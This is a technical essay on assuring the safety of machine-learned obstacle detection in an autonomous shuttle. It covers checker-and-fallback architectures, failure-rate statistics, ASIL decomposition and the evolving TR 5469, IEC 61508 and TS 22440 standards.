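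Each switch carries a risk. The new channel may lack information about a moving pedestrian, or the shuttle may brake suddenly in front of a car. If the shuttle switches to radar and back at each of ten gaps on the street, it makes 20 switches. If 1% of switches go wrong, the chance of at least one bad switch is 18%.

Designers can reduce this risk by delaying the return. The shuttle could stay in radar mode until both channels have agreed for 30 seconds, or until the next stop, where a bad switch does little harm. After three alarms in one trip, it could remain in radar mode until someone examines the recordings. Passengers would arrive later, but alarms that recur at the same place would show the developers which images are missing from the training data.

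Hardware faults can cause repeated switching too. In Stoffel's design, the original computer takes over again once its program has restarted. If the fault were permanent, the checksums would presumably soon differ again, and the cycle would repeat.

### Approved configurations and learning in service

Knight and Strunk allow a system to switch only among configurations its designers specified in advance. Their example is a drone that can lose its main power supply, its autopilot or the use of its rudder. They list eight combinations of these conditions, each with the functions that remain. If the rudder jams to the left, for instance, the flight-control software adjusts for it while the other programs continue.

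They used the proof checker PVS to show that every change of configuration leads to a configuration that suits the circumstances, finishes within its time limit, and maintains a stated safety condition throughout. They also restricted the order in which reconfiguration signals may occur.

The method relies on components that stop when they fail. A neural network that fails to detect a person keeps running, so designers need a checker that stops it when it detects a wrong output. The method's proof then covers only the errors that the checker catches.

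The method also suits frozen networks, with that limitation. The shuttle could carry one network for daylight and another for rain, plus the radar mode, and use a clock and a rain sensor to select among them. The developers can test all three configurations before the shuttle enters service. They have to keep the number of configurations small, though, because three have six possible changes between them, while ten have 90.

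IEC 61508 advises against dynamic reconfiguration from SIL 2 upwards. A standard that permitted switching among approved configurations would need to require at least the following:

- a complete list of configurations, with the exact version of every set of weights
- safety evidence for each configuration, together with its speed limit and operating domain
- for each permitted change, the trigger, the time limit and what the vehicle does in the meantime
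- tests of the spare on the scenes in which the main channel fails
- a measured probability that the switch works, including detection of the network's wrong outputs
- conditions for returning to normal and a limit on repeated switching

Installing a retrained network, by contrast, adds a configuration that was not on the list. Retraining can introduce mistakes that the old version did not make, as Bloomfield and colleagues found with their network for detecting attacks. The developers therefore have to repeat the tests, including those of the checker and the switch. Going back to an older version is safe only if they have tested it with the other components now in the vehicle.

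Learning in service continually creates new configurations. If each of 1,000 shuttles adjusted its weights to its own route, the fleet would have 1,000 different, untested networks by the evening. A verified fallback could limit the harm, but only from the hazards it was designed for. Developers can get most of the benefit of learning in service by having the shuttles record difficult scenes, retraining the network at the depot, and installing the new weights only after they have passed the same tests as the old ones.

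## How much safety a redundant architecture can be credited with

An assessor who approves the shuttle has to estimate how often it will fail dangerously and how much of its safety comes from the redundancy. The most direct way to find out is to run the complete vehicle, with its network, checker and fallback, and count the dangerous failures.

### What failure-free hours can show

Suppose the shuttle fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of n hours without such a failure is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. If the true rate were above 3/n, a run of n failure-free hours would have less than a 5% chance. After such a run, engineers therefore take 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the rate.

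| Rate to show, per hour | Upper limit of | Failure-free hours | One vehicle running without pause | Fleet of 1,000 shuttles, 10 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | 300,000 | 34 years | 30 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | 3 million | 340 years | 300 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | 30 million | 3,400 years | 8 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | 300 million | 34,000 years | 82 years |

One failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the test for SIL 3 would grow from 30 million to 47 million hours. If the developers correct the fault that caused the failure, they have a new system and, strictly, have to restart the test.

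Butler and Finelli examined the usual ways of shortening such tests and rejected them for life-critical software. Running more copies at once shortens the calendar time but doesn't reduce the total test hours needed. Reliability growth models extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as developers remove faults, but the faults that matter at 10⁻⁷ per hour are too rare to show up much in the data. Combining several versions doesn't help, because showing how often they fail together takes about as long as testing the combined system.

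Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking what an assessor should believe after a long run without failures. If the assessor starts with no preference for any failure rate, the probability that a system with t failure-free hours survives another s hours is t/(t + s). After 30 million failure-free hours, the fleet has only an even chance of another 30 million. The assessor can be 99% confident that it will run without failure for the next 300,000 hours, or 30 days of fleet operation. Other evidence, such as a careful development process, can improve these odds. But to justify an extremely low failure rate after a test of practical length, the assessor would have to be almost convinced of that rate before the test began.

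Some of that prior conviction can come from the belief that the system has no dangerous faults at all. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) discusses conservative Bayesian inference, which uses such a belief and assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a small braking program is free of dangerous faults. If the program then runs for t hours without failure, the probability that it survives another t hours is at least 97%, however the remaining 10% of belief is spread over possible failure rates. The probability that it never fails is at least 90%, and *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* gives lifetime freedom from failure as one reason for making claims about the probability of perfection.

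The method provides almost no guarantee for the shuttle's network, because the guarantee depends on the prior probability that the network has no faults. That probability is practically zero, since everyone expects the network to misread some images.

### Tests that match the use

The 3/n rule holds only if the test hours are a fair sample of the hours in service. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) consider random testing statistically valid when each kind of case is as likely in the test as in operation and the testers can tell correctly whether the system has failed. They think such testing can feasibly demonstrate failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000 demands (occasions on which the system has to act). By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate takes 30,000 demands without a failure.

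A change in the mix of conditions can invalidate the failure-rate bound from a very long test. Suppose the fleet completes 30 million failure-free hours, 1% of them in rain. The bound on the overall rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, but if failures occur only in rain, the rate there could be as high as 10⁻⁵ per hour. If a new timetable raises the share of hours in rain to 20%, the overall rate for the same shuttles could be as high as 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which supports SIL 1 instead of SIL 3.

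The National Academies describe this problem in medicine, where developers train an imaging system on patients at a university hospital, and a hospital with a very different mix of patients then uses it. They also mention a network that was meant to tell bears from dogs but relied on snow in the background. Test photographs from the same collection would also have shown snow behind the bears, so the network could have passed with an excellent score.

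The results are hard to judge correctly because, if the shuttle fails to detect a pedestrian who then steps back onto the kerb in time, its log looks like that of an ordinary trip.

### A complex channel beside a simple one

The British nuclear power station Sizewell B has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much software was free of faults, so it was required to fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and far simpler. Littlewood and Rushby's result grew out of the difficulty of assessing this pair.

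They call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and pB the probability that B is not perfect. "Perfect" means that B will never fail dangerously, however long it is in use. The argument has three steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail, and if B is perfect, that never happens.
2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever A does.
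3. B's perfection is a fact about B as a whole and does not vary from one demand to the next. Knowing that B is imperfect therefore does not change the probability that A fails on this particular demand.

The two probabilities therefore multiply:

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ pA × pB

If pA is 1 in 1,000 and an assessor is 99% sure that B is perfect, the bound on the pair's probability of failure on demand is 1 in 100,000. Demonstrating that figure by testing the pair would take 300,000 realistic demands without a failure, compared with 3,000 to test A alone to 1 in 1,000.

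The calculation treats pA and pB as known, but an assessor only has beliefs about them, and these may be linked. If A fails in a test, the assessor may start to wonder whether the engineers misunderstood a requirement that both channels share. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that a common fault defeats both channels, and assume that the system then fails on every demand:

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + pA × pB

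They think an assessor could defend a value of 10⁻⁷ for C but suggest the more cautious 10⁻⁵, which is also the recommended limit for common-cause claims in British civil nuclear systems. In the example, using 10⁻⁵ doubles the total to 2 in 100,000. Making A ten times better would then reduce the total only to 1.1 in 100,000.

#### Applying the bound to the shuttle

Suppose the shuttle's network misses 1 obstacle in 10,000, and the checker is a conventional lidar program that can brake on its own. If the assessor is 99% sure that the checker is perfect, at most 1 obstacle in a million gets past both, before adding C. The shuttle encounters 20 obstacles an hour, so the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, twice the upper limit for SIL 1. The same rate per demand would be excellent for a reactor that needs an emergency shutdown once a year. For the shuttle to reach SIL 3, C would have to be correspondingly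 small and the assessor would have to be 99.995% sure that the checker is perfect, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could justify that much confidence.

The hourly figure averages over a 99% chance that the checker stops every collision and a 1% chance that it is imperfect. The bound assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect checker would let through 0.002 obstacles an hour, or 20 a day in a fleet of 1,000. A supervised trial would reveal this on the first day. However, a checker that failed on only 1 in 1,000 of the obstacles the network missed would let one through about every 50 days, so a short trial could easily miss it. The bound and the tests therefore support each other, but even together they are not proof.

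A mathematical proof of the checker's code raises the assessor's confidence but does not guarantee that the checker is perfect, because the specification may be wrong, as with the rule that ignored obstacles below 60 cm. Littlewood and Rushby include the whole design of the channel in their claim, so the shuttle's lidar must also return usable echoes from every obstacle that matters. Fog would make the checker imperfect, so the designers can exclude it from the operating domain, or claim perfection only for a narrower task, such as stopping for stationary solid objects in clear air. They then have to measure pA on those same cases and find other evidence that the shuttle is safe when children run into the road.

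Each channel must also be able to reach the safe state alone, and the channels must share almost nothing. The shuttle's brakes are shared, so their failures need a separate calculation. The unnecessary stops that a second channel can add also need a separate calculation.

#### Why a second network gets no such credit

If B is a neural network, pB is practically 1, since any network that detects obstacles in camera images will miss some of them. The bound is then pA, so this method gives no credit for the second network. The second network may still catch many of the first network's misses, but to say how many, the assessor has to measure how often both networks fail on the same images.

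Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, relax the requirement from a perfect channel to a "quasi-perfect" one, which may fail extremely rarely. If that channel fails on at most 1 demand in 100 million, its failures add at most that much to the bound, even if the channels' failures are strongly linked. This makes the claim for a small program more believable, since most engineers are reluctant to call anything perfect. A network that misses 1 obstacle in 10,000 still fails far too often to count as quasi-perfect.

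### Splitting an ASIL between the network and its checker

Car developers usually reason about redundancy in grades instead of probabilities. Part 9 of ISO 26262 allows ASIL decomposition, in which they split a safety requirement between two sufficiently independent elements and may develop each to a lower grade. The grade QM (quality management) means that ordinary quality procedures are enough.

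| Original grade | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C + A, B + B, D + QM |
| ASIL C | B + A, C + QM |
| ASIL B | A + A, B + QM |
| ASIL A | A + QM |

Software is much cheaper to develop to a lower safety integrity level (SIL). *SafeDSE* (Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, 2026) uses estimates in which SIL 2 software costs 2.25 times as much to develop as software with no safety requirement, SIL 3 software about 5 times as much and SIL 4 software about 9 times as much.

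The standard credits redundancy only if each element satisfies the original requirement by itself. The developers must also analyse whether one element's failure could spread to the other and whether a shared cause could make both fail. The targets for random hardware failures stay at the original grade. When one element is the normal function and the other is its safety mechanism, the mechanism should get the higher grade.

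The obvious choice for the shuttle is to rate the network QM and the checker ASIL D, so that nobody has to show that a neural network meets requirements written for conventional code. The checker, a lidar program, must then satisfy "do not hit an obstacle" without the network. If it can, the split is sound, and the network contributes nothing to safety and serves only to make the ride smooth and avoid unnecessary stops. If it cannot, for instance because it does not predict where a child will run, the developers cannot use the split for that hazard, because neither component could be relied on to prevent the collision.

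The other splits for ASIL D require at least ASIL A from the network, so the developers would again have to apply Part 6 to a trained model. With B + B they could use two networks, one in each element, but errors common to both would limit the gain in safety. If QM counts as 0 and A to D count as 1 to 4, the grades in every permitted split add up to the original grade. Exponents add in the same way when the probabilities of independent failures are multiplied. The standard does not assign failure probabilities to software grades, but if each step meant a tenfold reduction, then to reach ASIL D, two ASIL B elements would have to fail together 100 times less often than either fails alone. In the most diverse of the three detector pairs that Nagao and Machida tested, about a quarter of the errors were shared, which limits the gain to a factor of four.

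Independence also restricts what the checker may read. If the checker uses the network's obstacle list and the network misses a pedestrian, the error spreads from the QM element to the ASIL D one, the kind of failure the analysis is supposed to exclude. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) avoids this in its example by using machine learning only in a sensor component and not in the guards that monitor the system. The guards need more assurance than the sensor, and a learned component inside them might make their behaviour impossible to verify.

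### Safety arguments generated with the design

Even a good split can fail because of where the parts run. A checker on the same processor core as the program it checks cannot protect against a hardware fault in that core. Moving the checker to another core solves this but may delay its result. The tool SafeDSE (Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, October 2026) chooses the split and the placement of its parts together.

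For each function, the tool chooses from a catalogue of arrangements, such as a program with a checker, two channels that must agree, or three versions with a voter. It also chooses the processor cores and the schedule, and searches for the cheapest design that runs fast enough. A separate program then verifies the result, and a generator turns that program's checks into a safety argument. The argument is a tree of claims, and each claim at the end of a branch must either cite a passed check or be marked open, with a reason.

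The researchers compared this joint search with simple rules that fix the arrangement first and then place it on the processors. On nine benchmark designs, the joint search always found a workable design at the lowest cost under their pricing. Each fixed rule either failed on some designs or cost more. For example, two of the rules chose a pair of full channels for functions at SIL 3. In a speech-processing program, the two channels had to run one after the other, so each cycle took at least 340 time units where 235 were otherwise possible. The tests assumed that a checker needs only 30% of the main program's time, so it fitted easily, but a checker that has to analyse images itself may need much more.

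In the generated arguments, 49 to 62% of the end claims cited a check, such as whether the checker ran on different hardware or whether the schedule was fast enough. The other end claims stayed open, including the claim that the chosen technique is effective against the faults of concern. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki do not calculate failure rates or diagnostic coverage, and they do not claim in any of the arguments that a design has reached a SIL. They also exclude design faults that reappear in every implementation.

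These limits are reasonable for the conventional signal and image programs in the benchmarks. If engineers used the tool for the shuttle, it could show that the network and its checker have separate power supplies and clocks. The claim that the checker notices the person behind the umbrella would be one of those left open. That is still useful, because the assessor can then see from the argument exactly which evidence is missing.

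A generated argument can also look complete when it is wrong. An early version of the generator did not have three-version programming in its catalogue, but it still produced a well-formed argument for a function with three versions. That argument justified the function by its development process alone, and it passed the tool's own audit. The current generator produces no argument in such a case.

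### A failure probability for each situation

A checker's value depends on what the network gets wrong, so someone still has to estimate pA. In *CUBICS* (August 2026), Herd, Kelly and Trapp object to the common practice of using a single pA for all conditions. Their method divides the operating domain into situations, such as "fog at dawn or dusk", and counts successes and failures separately for each.

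With r successes and s failures in a situation, the method calculates

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

expected success rate = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

Without any data, the uncertainty is 1 and the expected rate is 50%. Both change as observations arrive. If the vehicle estimates an 80% probability of rain, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather. The method then combines the estimates for each situation into an overall estimate, weighting them by how often each situation occurs.

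In a simulation of 5,000 operating cycles with eight situations, the estimates approached the failure rates the researchers had built in. They then applied the method to a current object detector, trained and tested on a public dataset of 100,000 road images. The table shows how many of the labelled people the detector found.

| Situation | People found | People in the images | Share found | Uncertainty |
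|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 24,650 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 4,242 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 375 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 22 | 23% | 0.083 |

The detector missed 17 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk, which the overall figure does not show. When Herd and colleagues combined the situations, they got the same average as before but 15 to 25 times as much uncertainty, depending on the type of object. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate in such fog is about 8% to 45%, so even with only 22 people, the detector is almost certainly worse there than overall. Herd and colleagues treat the fog result mainly as a reason to collect more data or restrict where the vehicle may operate, which understates the evidence.

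The share found is not the probability that a shuttle hits someone, because many of the people in the images were probably far away or partly hidden, and a vehicle takes many images of a person as it approaches. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their method counts missing a nearby person the same as missing a distant one.

The method also needs a manageable number of situations. Ten conditions with three values each make 59,049 combinations. Testers would need about 1.8 billion encounters without a miss to show that the network misses fewer than 1 person in 10,000 in every combination. The fleet of 1,000 shuttles would take 24 years to collect them if all combinations were equally common, and longer in practice because some are rarer than others. Grouping similar situations reduces the number, but the average for "clear, daytime" may then hide a high miss rate for people behind umbrellas,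 just as the overall figure hid the high miss rate in fog. The method also doesn't cover situations that nobody has put on the list.

The vehicle may also assign observations to the wrong situation. In the study, counting some clear-day results as fog made the detector appear better in fog than it was. A small amount of wrongly assigned data was enough to do this because there was so little real fog data. Errors in the sensor that recognises fog therefore limit how accurate the estimate can be.

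### Trusting the architecture or the model

Engineers disagree about where most of this evidence should come from. Bloomfield and Rushby want to trust learned components as little as possible. They argue that assuring a critical component requires an almost complete understanding of its behaviour, which nobody can get for a large network. They would surround the network with simpler guards, some of them conventional programs that engineers can verify thoroughly. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they complain that attention is moving from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", the opposite of what they think is required.

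The difficulty is that a guard needs information about the vehicle's surroundings. Goodloe explains in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that a runtime check needs a precise specification. A program can check whether an aircraft stays inside a permitted area, but it cannot check whether a classifier has correctly recognised a bluebird, because nobody can specify precisely what a bluebird looks like in an image. Goodloe concludes that engineers should for now concentrate on systems that have such specifications. That advice would keep learned perception out of the shuttle unless another component can guarantee safety.

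The National Academies expect more of the model itself. They accept that learned perception will never be perfect and that the rest of the system has to allow for this, for example by slowing down when it cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. But they point out that a detector for unfamiliar objects, or for conditions outside the operating domain, may itself be a learned component and make mistakes. They conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because training favours common cases over rare ones, and that developers should redesign them to maintain a verified accuracy throughout the operating domain. They add that a separate team should collect its own test data and measure the errors in each scenario.

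Bloomfield and Rushby concede that many guards need machine learning to perceive their surroundings, so assurance has to draw on both approaches. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) goes further and describes the view that nobody can assure the accuracy of the learned world model an autonomous vehicle uses to plan its movements. They propose reducing how much depends on that model, for instance by using several different perception systems or restricting each to a narrow set of conditions.

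Supporters of the guarded approach can add that a guard's task is often easier than the network's, as it is for the shuttle's lidar program. They can also ask how anyone would verify the accuracy the National Academies want. Road tests cannot practically demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour for a model that changes every few months. The National Academies themselves find that developers cannot check before deployment whether their examples of unfamiliar objects resemble the ones the system will encounter.

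The case for evidence about the model still holds despite these replies, because simple guards either leave gaps or become very cautious. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes that a guard may constrain the learned component so much that the component becomes less effective. The model also does not have to reach 10⁻⁷ alone. The National Academies suggest that designers consider the cost of handling the model's errors elsewhere when they choose its accuracy.

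Littlewood and Rushby's formula supports combining the two approaches, since it needs both a measured pA for the network and confidence in the checker. With no evidence about the network, an assessor would have to set pA to 1, and the shuttle's safety would depend on the checker alone. Bloomfield and Rushby are still right to start with the checker. Improving the network from 1 miss in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 only halves the bound, and engineers have to repeat the measurement after every retraining. Good evidence for a small checker can reduce the bound a hundredfold, and it remains valid when the network changes, as long as the checker and its operating domain stay the same.

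For a wall, a parked car or a person standing behind an umbrella, the shuttle's designers can rely mainly on the lidar program and treat the network as additional help. But for a child at the kerb, they have to either slow the shuttle or show how often the network fails to predict that the child will run, in each kind of weather and light.

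## Extending the industrial and automotive standards

The committees for the industrial and car standards have begun to write rules for learned components. For industrial systems, they are building on ISO/IEC TR 5469, the 2024 technical report that interprets Table A.2 for AI. According to the report, mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and some forbid it. A technical report contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it, but the drafts for the third edition of IEC 61508 adopt the report's terms.

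### Technology classes and usage levels

TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, first sorts AI components by how well existing methods suit them:

- **Class I:** Developers can build and review the component under existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** Existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk as far as necessary.
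- **Class III:** Existing standards are not enough, and nobody knows which additional methods would be.

One component can contain elements from different classes. The software libraries that run the shuttle's network can be class I, while the network is more likely to be class II or III. A model whose parameters come from data can still be class I if engineers can analyse and verify those parameters afterwards.

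The usage level describes what the AI does. The examples in the last column apply the levels to the shuttle.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, can decide automatically | Network whose obstacle list triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, cannot decide automatically | Network that reports a dirty lens to the depot |
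| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | Language model that writes part of the braking program |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | Language model that writes part of a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Network that drives while a separate lidar program guards against collisions |
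| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Network that counts passengers on an isolated computer |

For class I, existing standards apply at every level. For class II, levels A1 to C need an "appropriate set of requirements", which developers have to put together themselves. For class III, according to TR 5469, there is no known adequate set at these levels. At level D, existing standards are enough for any class. Level D is also the only level at which a component may keep learning in service.

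### Classifying the shuttle's network

If the shuttle brakes only when its network detects an obstacle, the network is at level A1. Its class is harder to determine because it depends on both the network and how much risk reduction its task requires. On a fenced site at 5 m/s, additional tests and a restricted operating domain might be enough, which would make the network class II. In city traffic at 15 m/s, with a target of SIL 3, nobody knows how to show that the same network is good enough, so it would be class III.

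Suppose the designers give the safety function to a lidar program that can brake on its own. The network then moves to level C, because its mistakes still determine how often the lidar program has to intervene. If the network misses 1 obstacle in 10,000 and the shuttle encounters 20 an hour, the lidar program has to intervene once every 500 hours. If retraining made the network miss 1 in 100, it would have to intervene every 5 hours.

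TR 5469 has no adequate methods for a class III network at level C either, so the designers would have to reach level D by showing that the shuttle is safe whatever the network does. To keep collisions below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper limit for SIL 2, the lidar program may fail on 1 in 2,000 of the obstacles the network misses if the designers can rely on the network to detect the rest. At level D they cannot rely on the network at all, so the lidar program may fail on only 1 obstacle in 20 million.

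A learned checker is harder to assign to a level. TR 5469 gives diagnostic functions as an example of level A2, but adds that the evaluation can change with the role of the diagnosis. If the shuttle's fallback brakes as soon as the checker rejects an image, the checker should count as A1, because nobody intervenes between the decision and the brakes. A checker that only marks images for later review would be A2.

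A checker's class is a poor guide to how well it works. The out-of-distribution detector in the landing study uses four fitted curves, each with two shape parameters. Engineers can review these eight numbers and a threshold, so the detector could well be class I, but it did hardly better than chance. An autoencoder might catch more, but it would be class II or III because nobody can review its weights in the same way.

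### From properties to acceptance criteria

For class II components, TR 5469 divides the work into three stages: acquiring data, training the model and using it. At each stage, developers choose desirable properties, break them into topics, select methods for each topic and derive acceptance criteria from those methods. An overall argument must then connect the criteria to a general principle for accepting risk, such as reducing it as far as reasonably practicable.

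For the shuttle, one property of the data could be that the images represent all permitted weather. The developers could count the people in the images for each kind of weather and set a minimum count for rain at dusk. For training, they could limit the share of people the network misses in that condition. For use on the road, they could require the checker to catch a minimum share of the remaining misses. TR 5469 provides this procedure but does not specify values for the limit or the minimums.

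It also recommends including more of the rare events that would do great harm, in proportion to their risk. This is sensible, but the resulting error rate is not the error rate on the road. The network in the earlier example misses about 2 pedestrians in 10,000 on the road, where rain at dusk is rare. If rain at dusk made up half of the test, the network would miss about 50 in 10,000.

### Three architectures

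TR 5469 describes three ways to protect a system from its learned component:

- A conventional backup function takes over when a detector finds a problem. This is the checker with fallback.
- A supervisor restricts the learned component to a safe set of actions, as the control barrier filter does.
- Several learned components run in parallel, and a voter or another program combines their outputs.

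Designers can combine these options, though the report says that one can be sufficient. This overstates the protection voting provides, because a voter does not protect against a mistake that most of its networks make. A conventional fallback or supervisor can keep the shuttle safe even when the network is wrong, as long as it has correct information about the surroundings.

The report warns that if a supervisor's limits are too tight, the learned component merely imitates the limiter and offers no benefit. A human supervisor can even add risk. In the report's example, a driver unaware of black ice takes control because the automated vehicle seems to be driving too carefully.

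Developers should determine which faults a runtime monitor detects, how those faults appear, how well different monitors perform, and what the system should do after an alarm. The monitor may use AI if the developers justify its independence from the main component. One suggestion is to train a simpler network on the main network's outputs and labelled data to predict how reliable each output is. Such a monitor can inherit gaps in the labels, such as half-hidden pedestrians who were not labelled.

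TR 5469 is more useful on fault models and change control. It suggests analysing faults in the data, model and learning process with guide words, a method from hazard analysis. For example, the word "missing", applied to labels, would prompt developers to check whether the labellers left people out. A similar analysis of each step in the training process can reveal sources of bias before deployment.

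It recommends that developers write a protocol in advance that specifies what will trigger a change and how they will respond. Triggers include planned updates, anomalies in operation and outdated requirements. The amount of revalidation depends on the impact of the change. Engineers can often limit that impact to a few modules in a conventional program, but retraining affects the whole network.

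The report sets no minimum coverage for a checker, gives no method for calculating how many errors redundant networks share, and does not explain how to assess a switch between configurations. Developers have to address these remaining gaps in their own safety arguments.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

National committees finished voting on the final drafts of IEC 61508 Parts 1, 2, 3 and 7 on 13 November 2026. The project record for Part 1, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), still listed it as in development when voting closed. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until the new edition is published, developers must use the 2010 edition.

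The 2025 draft of Part 1 contains the clearest statement on AI. BSI, the British standards body, published the draft's scope for comment in *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. The draft applies to class I algorithms and, in combination with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on AI and functional safety, to class II algorithms. It does not extend the standard to class III algorithms, but a note allows SILs for the hardware that runs them.

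Under this wording, the shuttle's computer could meet the hardware requirements for SIL 3 while running a network that the standard does not cover. Buyers could easily misunderstand a label such as "SIL 3 computer". According to another note in the draft, the standard assigns no final SIL to part of a safety function, so the label would not apply to obstacle detection as a whole.

The draft of Part 3 contradicts Part 1. Its scope, also published by BSI, includes classes I, II and III unconditionally, although a note refers readers to TR 5469 and TS 22440. Read literally, the scope would apply the software requirements even to networks for which nobody knows adequate methods. This is probably a drafting error, because according to the foreword of IEC's 2025 draft, Part 3 addresses AI only through references in its scope to external guidance.

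It is uncertain how the final text resolves this. The summary of changes for the final draft of Part 1 still lists a clarification on AI and technology classes, so the classes appear to remain, but the summary does not include the scope's wording. AI was the first item in the 2025 list of changes to Part 3 but is absent from the IEC's 2026 list.

#### What class II would allow developers to claim

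IEC's 2025 draft of Part 4, on definitions, still lets developers treat a safety function's target failure rate as achieved if they have met all the requirements. For a class II network, these would include those in TS 22440. A network that met them could then qualify for a SIL without a measured failure rate, as conventional software already can.

That would be a major change, and the case for it is weaker than for conventional software. The draft bases its requirements against systematic faults on practical industry experience. Engineers have decades of experience with careful specification, reviews and testing of written programs, but no comparable record showing that a particular way of collecting images and training a network leads to fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. The requirements for learned components should therefore include measured error rates, at least until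 such experience exists.

#### The two rows under review

TR 5469 marked two rows of Table A.2, AI for fault correction and dynamic reconfiguration, as under review. In the 2025 draft of Part 7, which describes the techniques, the entry on AI fault correction has been replaced with "Not Used" (IEC, 2025). According to the foreword to Part 3, this phrase marks deleted techniques, so the row has very probably been deleted from Table A.2 as well. Many readers took that row for a general ban on AI. Even without it, a network that corrects faults would still have to meet the requirements for its class.

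The new edition's contents list still has an entry on dynamic reconfiguration, which suggests that Table A.2 keeps its row too. The list gives no grades, so it doesn't show whether the new edition still advises against the technique from SIL 2 upwards. None of the published lists of changes mentions switching among approved configurations. Unless the final text adds something on this, the shuttle's developers will have to justify the change from camera to radar mode themselves.

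#### Diagnostics, common causes and changes

Part 2, on hardware and systems, adds requirements on diagnostic functions and an annex of requirements on common cause failures, according to the IEC's summary of its final draft. Part 3 now refers to Part 2 for software used in diagnostics. Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), a blog post from a technology consultancy, reports that the new edition clarifies how to deal with dormant failures in diagnostics and requires developers to specify how software detects and announces its own faults.

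Like the Airbus monitor channels, the shuttle's checker can fail without anyone noticing, so it needs regular tests, for example with artificial radar echoes. These tests do not measure what share of the network's errors the checker catches. Nothing in the published summaries suggests that the new edition extends diagnostic coverage from hardware failures to errors made by machine-learned components.

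The new edition may also lead developers to analyse common causes earlier. The 2010 edition lists the analysis of shared failures in diverse software in its table on functional safety assessment. The 2025 draft of Part 3 replaces that table with additional requirements in Table A.2, on architecture. The final draft also moves software failure analysis to architectural design. Designers who discover at that stage that two networks start from the same pretrained model can still choose a different model for one of them. But the summaries do not mention training data, labels or pretrained models, so developers will probably have to add these causes to the analysis themselves.

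Part 3 also adds requirements on regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that worked before. This is particularly relevant to retrained networks. Part 7 has revised guidance on software with a long record of use. Its 2025 draft includes the conditions under which past operation is a good guide to future use.

Part 3 has a new annex with guidance on "data driven systems". Its headings in the 2025 draft concern systems with few or many configurable parameters. Although the name suggests machine learning, there is no sign that the annex covers weights that come from training.

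### An unfinished specification

ISO and IEC originally planned TS 22440 as a single document. According to the project record at Serbia's standards institute, it was to cover AI within safety functions, conventional functions that protect against AI, and AI as a development tool. ISO and IEC cancelled that project in May 2024 and now plan three parts, with requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and examples in Part 3. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to the same institute. A technical specification at that stage normally needs another vote before publication.

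The order of publication matters most for Part 1 of TS 22440. If IEC 61508 comes out first, developers of class II components will have a standard that in principle covers their network but refers to requirements that are not yet final. They cannot meet all the requirements, so they cannot make the claim described above. They could follow TR 5469 or a draft of TS 22440, but assessors might disagree on whether to accept this.

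The draft scope of IEC 61508 refers to TS 22440 without a year, so by the usual IEC convention the latest edition applies. The requirements of TS 22440 could therefore take effect, and later change, without a new edition of IEC 61508. That suits a field in which methods change quickly, but it can create problems for a product with a long life. The shuttle's developers might train a network under one edition of TS 22440 and retrain it three years later under another. They should agree with the assessor beforehand which edition applies to the retrained network, and record this in their protocol for changes.

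### Road vehicles: ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

The car industry separated malfunctions from other dangerous behaviour before it wrote rules for AI. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or limits in performance that can cause harm even when nothing is broken. TR 5469 lists ISO 21448, which has an annex on machine learning, among the standards that already contain material on AI.

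ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The aim is to make known hazards acceptably rare and to find as many unknown ones as possible. The person behind the umbrella is an unknown hazardous scenario until a test reveals the problem. The umbrella then becomes a known triggering condition, meaning one that sets off the dangerous behaviour. The developers can add images, use another sensor or restrict the operating domain, and then test again.

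ISO 21448 provides the fault model that ISO 26262 lacks for a network that works exactly as trained. It does not list every triggering condition, and nobody could write such a list for a city street. It also has no equivalent of the hardware tables for deciding how much credit to give a checker or a second network, so developers have to set and justify their own acceptance criteria.

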